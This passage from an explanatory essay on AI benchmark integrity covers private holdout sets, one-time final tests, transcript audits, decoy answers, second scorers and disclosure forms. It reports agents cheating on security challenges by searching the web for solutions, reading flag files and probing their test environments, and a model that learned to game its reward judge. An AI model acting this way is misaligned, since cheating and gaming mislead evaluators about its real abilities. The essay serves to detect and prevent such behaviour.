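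Angulo and colleagues recommend publishing the procedure that generates the tasks, so that others can make fresh ones that a model has not memorised. But a developer can use the same procedure to generate a million training examples, which would make distributional contamination worse. Publishing the procedure therefore works best when the evaluator can also change the pattern of the tasks.

#### A final test used once

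If an outside party runs a final test once, the improver can't have adapted to its results. The test still has to be large enough to detect the gain. If the old and new systems get different results on 15% of 500 tasks, the measured gain has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the test could easily miss a true gain of 3 points.

The developer should agree to publication before seeing the result. Otherwise it could commission several final tests and publish the best, much as some developers did with private variants on Chatbot Arena. The developer also needs new tasks for its next model, because if it has changed the model in response to the first result, the old final test has become part of the improvement loop.

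None of this helps if the final test uses the same faulty scorer, or if its questions come from documents in the model's training data.

### Who keeps the private test?

Someone has to hold the hidden tasks. ARC Prize sends its semi-private set to model providers but keeps another set fully private for its Kaggle competition, where entries run offline on the competition's own computers. Keeping the set fully private protects the tasks much better, but it excludes models available only through their developers' servers.

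FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, began with a weaker arrangement. OpenAI paid for the benchmark, but its funding became widely known only in December 2024, after the benchmark's release. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that was still being finalised. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. It was to receive the holdout questions but not their solutions.

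ARC Prize's arrangement with providers requires less trust than FrontierMath's arrangement with OpenAI. A provider that broke its promise to ARC Prize not to retain the data would have the prompts but would still need to work out the answers. OpenAI had most of the FrontierMath solutions, so only its promise prevented it from using them. A developer that can see the problems may also choose training data or tune a harness to suit them, even if it doesn't train on the problems themselves. A stronger safeguard is useful even when everyone acts in good faith, because in a large company the people who made the promise may not be the people who assemble the training data.

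The holdout lets Epoch AI check only roughly whether access made a difference. If a model solved 40% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has and 30% of 50 holdout problems, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be chance. The check also assumes that the two sets are equally hard, which random selection would ensure on average. OpenAI would receive the holdout questions, so its staff could in principle solve them.

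### Reading the transcripts

Even a well-sealed test needs an audit, since the evaluator may have missed a route. The study by Kouremetis and colleagues is one of the most detailed examples. They ran each of their 22 models under three different instructions and reviewed all 1,518 transcripts in four stages:

1. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and looked for cheating.
2. A program searched for suspicious patterns, such as the name of a security contest in a web search.
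3. If the program flagged something that the judge had not, the judge looked at that action again.
4. A person settled the remaining disagreements and checked the judge's less confident verdicts.

They added the program because the judge tended to miss evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. But the program raised many false alarms. The command `cat /flag` prints a file containing the secret string. Running it on the agent's own computer is cheating, but sending it to the target system as part of an attack is the intended way to solve some challenges. The judge could usually distinguish the two from the context.

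The study doesn't report how much cheating the four stages missed together. When the judge and the program both found nothing, the transcript often received no further review. An evaluator could estimate the miss rate by having people read a random sample of the runs marked clean. If they found no cheating in 100 of them, the true rate of cheating among such runs would probably be below 3%.

The study's broad definition of cheating, which included failed attempts, also helps explain why it found far more cheating than Meerkat, an earlier audit that Kouremetis and colleagues cite. Meerkat required evidence that an agent had found a published solution or tampered with a test, and it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

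#### Telling agents not to cheat

The study used three conditions to test whether instructions alone can reduce cheating. The baseline included no instruction about cheating. The standard instruction told agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. The severe instruction listed the prohibited actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Instruction | Runs with attempted cheating | Passes that involved cheating | Total pass rate | Clean pass rate |
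|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 37.1% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Standard | 18.6% | 14.7% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| Severe | 8.5% | 5.9% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

These figures leave out 23 runs in which Grok 4.20 stopped without seriously attempting the tasks.

The instructions clearly helped, are easy to add, and make the results easier to interpret. Agents in the baseline had web search and no rule against using it to find a solution, so the 33.0% partly measures what agents do when nobody has told them the rules. The 18.6% under the standard instruction is a better estimate of how often they break a rule they have been given.

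Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted to cheat in 65.2% of baseline runs and in none under the severe instruction, but its clean passes fell from 20 under the standard instruction to 14 under the severe one. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues warn that a difference of four tasks or fewer could be chance. In a shorter blog version, they say the instructions backfired on four models, but in the full paper they couldn't distinguish those increases in cheating from noise.

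They also suggest that the severe instruction may have redirected some cheating from web searches to probing the test environment. Web cheating fell from 161 runs to 25, which is far too large a drop to be chance, but probing rose from 15 to 20, which could be chance. Seven models probed the environment only under the severe instruction, which looks more suggestive, but the paper doesn't report how many did so only in the baseline.

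Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as a control, because an evaluator can't certify a test by relying on the tested system to obey. That is the right standard for certification, but an evaluator should still give the instruction and then check the transcripts to see whether the system followed it.

### Reruns, decoys and a second scorer

The evaluator can rerun tasks without the source of the leak to see which ones the agent solves on its own, as Jain did on SWE-bench Pro by removing project history and web access. To learn how much each source contributed, the evaluator should remove the history alone, then the web alone, then both. An agent that loses one source may switch to the other, so removing only one at a time can make it seem that neither helped.

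Reruns also vary by chance. Among tasks where Kouremetis and colleagues found no cheating in either of two conditions, the result changed between pass and fail 18.9% of the time. At that rate, a drop of up to about 18 points on 23 tasks, or about 4 points on 500, would be within the range expected by chance. Running each version several times narrows that range.

Decoy answers can reveal cheating even when an agent's transcript is incomplete. The evaluator puts a false answer where an honest agent has no reason to look, such as in a fake answer key in a hidden folder. If the decoy is a random eight-digit number and the agent submits it, the agent almost certainly read the file. BAITBENCH and CheatBench similarly use planted shortcuts to measure how often agents cheat.

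A decoy won't catch an agent that reads the false answer, checks it and rejects it. A decoy can also spoil the test if it appears where honest agents look. For example, a wrong answer on an ordinary documentation page would mislead an agent doing proper research.

To detect grader gaming, an evaluator needs a second scorer that plays no part in training or promotion. Wan and colleagues trained a model to use a computer and compared its pass rates under the judge model that supplied the training reward and under the benchmark's fixed rules. With CUAJudge, an earlier judge, the pass rate rose by 30.1 points under the judge but only 5.1 under the rules. With SeekJudge, the rises were 13.7 and 9.5 points.

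The large gap for CUAJudge is a strong sign that the model had learned to satisfy the judge without doing the tasks. But in 71 other cases where a judge model and fixed rules disagreed, human reviewers sided with the judge more often than with the rules. A growing gap between two scorers should therefore prompt a human review of the cases where they differ.

### Reporting the score

Angulo and colleagues designed a four-field disclosure form to go with each published score, and checked how often existing documents already contain the same information. They sampled 41 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and included 38 of them.

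| Field | What a complete entry gives | Documents with full information | Agreement between coders (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | The score, number of tasks and uncertainty for each subgroup | 39% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | The harness and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how they were combined | 13% | 0.10 |
| Contamination controls | The status of each of the five types | 0–8% for each type | 0.00–0.33 |
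| Regeneration | Whether others can generate new items, and how | 11% | 0.35 |

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason, such as that nobody outside the developer could know, the evaluator didn't check, or the information is confidential. The "unknown" option lets evaluators answer honestly about closed models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. The reason shows which gaps were avoidable, since evaluators can always review their own transcripts.

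Angulo and colleagues give an example based on a clinical genomics benchmark. The example lists direct contamination as controlled because the answers are unpublished and the files carry a canary string. Derivative contamination is listed as not controlled because the questions come from published case reports. Temporal contamination is listed as unknown because developers report their own training cutoffs and nobody can verify them. Acquired contamination is listed as controlled because the network was off and people had reviewed the transcripts. Under the form's rule, this last entry should be "unknown", because nobody monitored whether the agent broke out of its environment.

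#### How far to trust the audit

The two outside coders disagreed about much more than the types of contamination. In the main comparison, they gave the same code 65% of the time, and the median weighted kappa across the eight items was 0.21. When one coder later repeated some of the work, the kappa with their own earlier codes was 0.84, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

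The coders disagreed partly because they weren't always judging the same score. They were supposed to pick the first capability score in each document, but they named the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 documents. They also disagreed about what counts as an identified harness. One of the paper's authors, who hadn't coded any documents, settled 98 of the 280 codes.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the conclusion that most documents leave out this information is well supported. About 60% of the entries were missing altogether, and no document covered all five types of contamination. The low agreement is also weak evidence of how well the form would work for its intended users, because an evaluator filling it in knows which harness they used, whereas the coders had to work it out from someone else's report.

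The form can't detect a false statement, and it has no field for flaws in the scorer. For a self-improving system, it also needs to record how the hidden test influenced the search, including the number of candidates scored, what the improver learned from each result and how the evaluator chose the final version. Without this record, readers can't tell whether the evaluator followed the limits on feedback described earlier.

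Reports on agents should also give the clean pass rate next to the total and define cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of the seven developers whose models they tested. Four had evaluated cybersecurity skills, but none of the four described auditing those results for cheating. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 excluded runs with cheating from its software engineering scores, so such reporting is feasible.

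### What secrecy costs

A private benchmark is harder to check for mistakes. OpenAI could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they were public. With a private benchmark, outsiders may see only that every model fails certain questions, without knowing whether those questions are hard or wrong.

Giving a few outside experts confidential access would help find faulty tasks. If they reviewed a random 100 of 1,000 tasks and found 10 faulty ones, the rate for the whole set would probably be between about 5% and 17%. The evaluator could also publish old tasks when new ones replace them. Both approaches reduce secrecy, but a small loss is worth accepting to find out whether the scores are meaningful.

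Keeping the items secret also doesn't stop a developer from training narrowly for the kinds of task it expects. A developer that knows a private benchmark consists of bug reports from Python projects can concentrate on Python bugs without seeing any items. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that evaluators should therefore hide the task types as well as the items.

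Suppose an evaluator can test only Python but picks each year's task type in secret. A developer that thinks Python, Java and Rust are equally likely gets the best expected score by training for all three. The evaluator has thus encouraged progress in two languages it can't test. In Truong and colleagues' model, the loss from narrow training depends on how far the developer's expectations differ from what users need.

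This advantage wears off as the developer sees what the evaluator picks. If the evaluator reveals k task types in each of t rounds, out of N that matter to users, the proof limits the loss to

4kt / (kt + N),

for scores between 0 and 1 and a developer whose initial expectations match users' needs. Revealing fewer types slows the learning but makes each score noisier, because the variance of a score based on k types is roughly proportional to 1/k.

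The formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size. With 400 task types and four revealed per round, it allows a loss of up to 0.36 after ten rounds, which is already very large. After 34 rounds the formula gives a value above 1, the largest possible loss, so it no longer sets a limit. Truong and colleagues' experiment is a simulation, with skills estimated from AI systems' answers to an exam benchmark, so it doesn't show how real developers would respond.

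Their advice to keep adding task types is still sensible, because a developer can't prepare narrowly for a test that keeps expanding. But adding them takes a lot of work. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.
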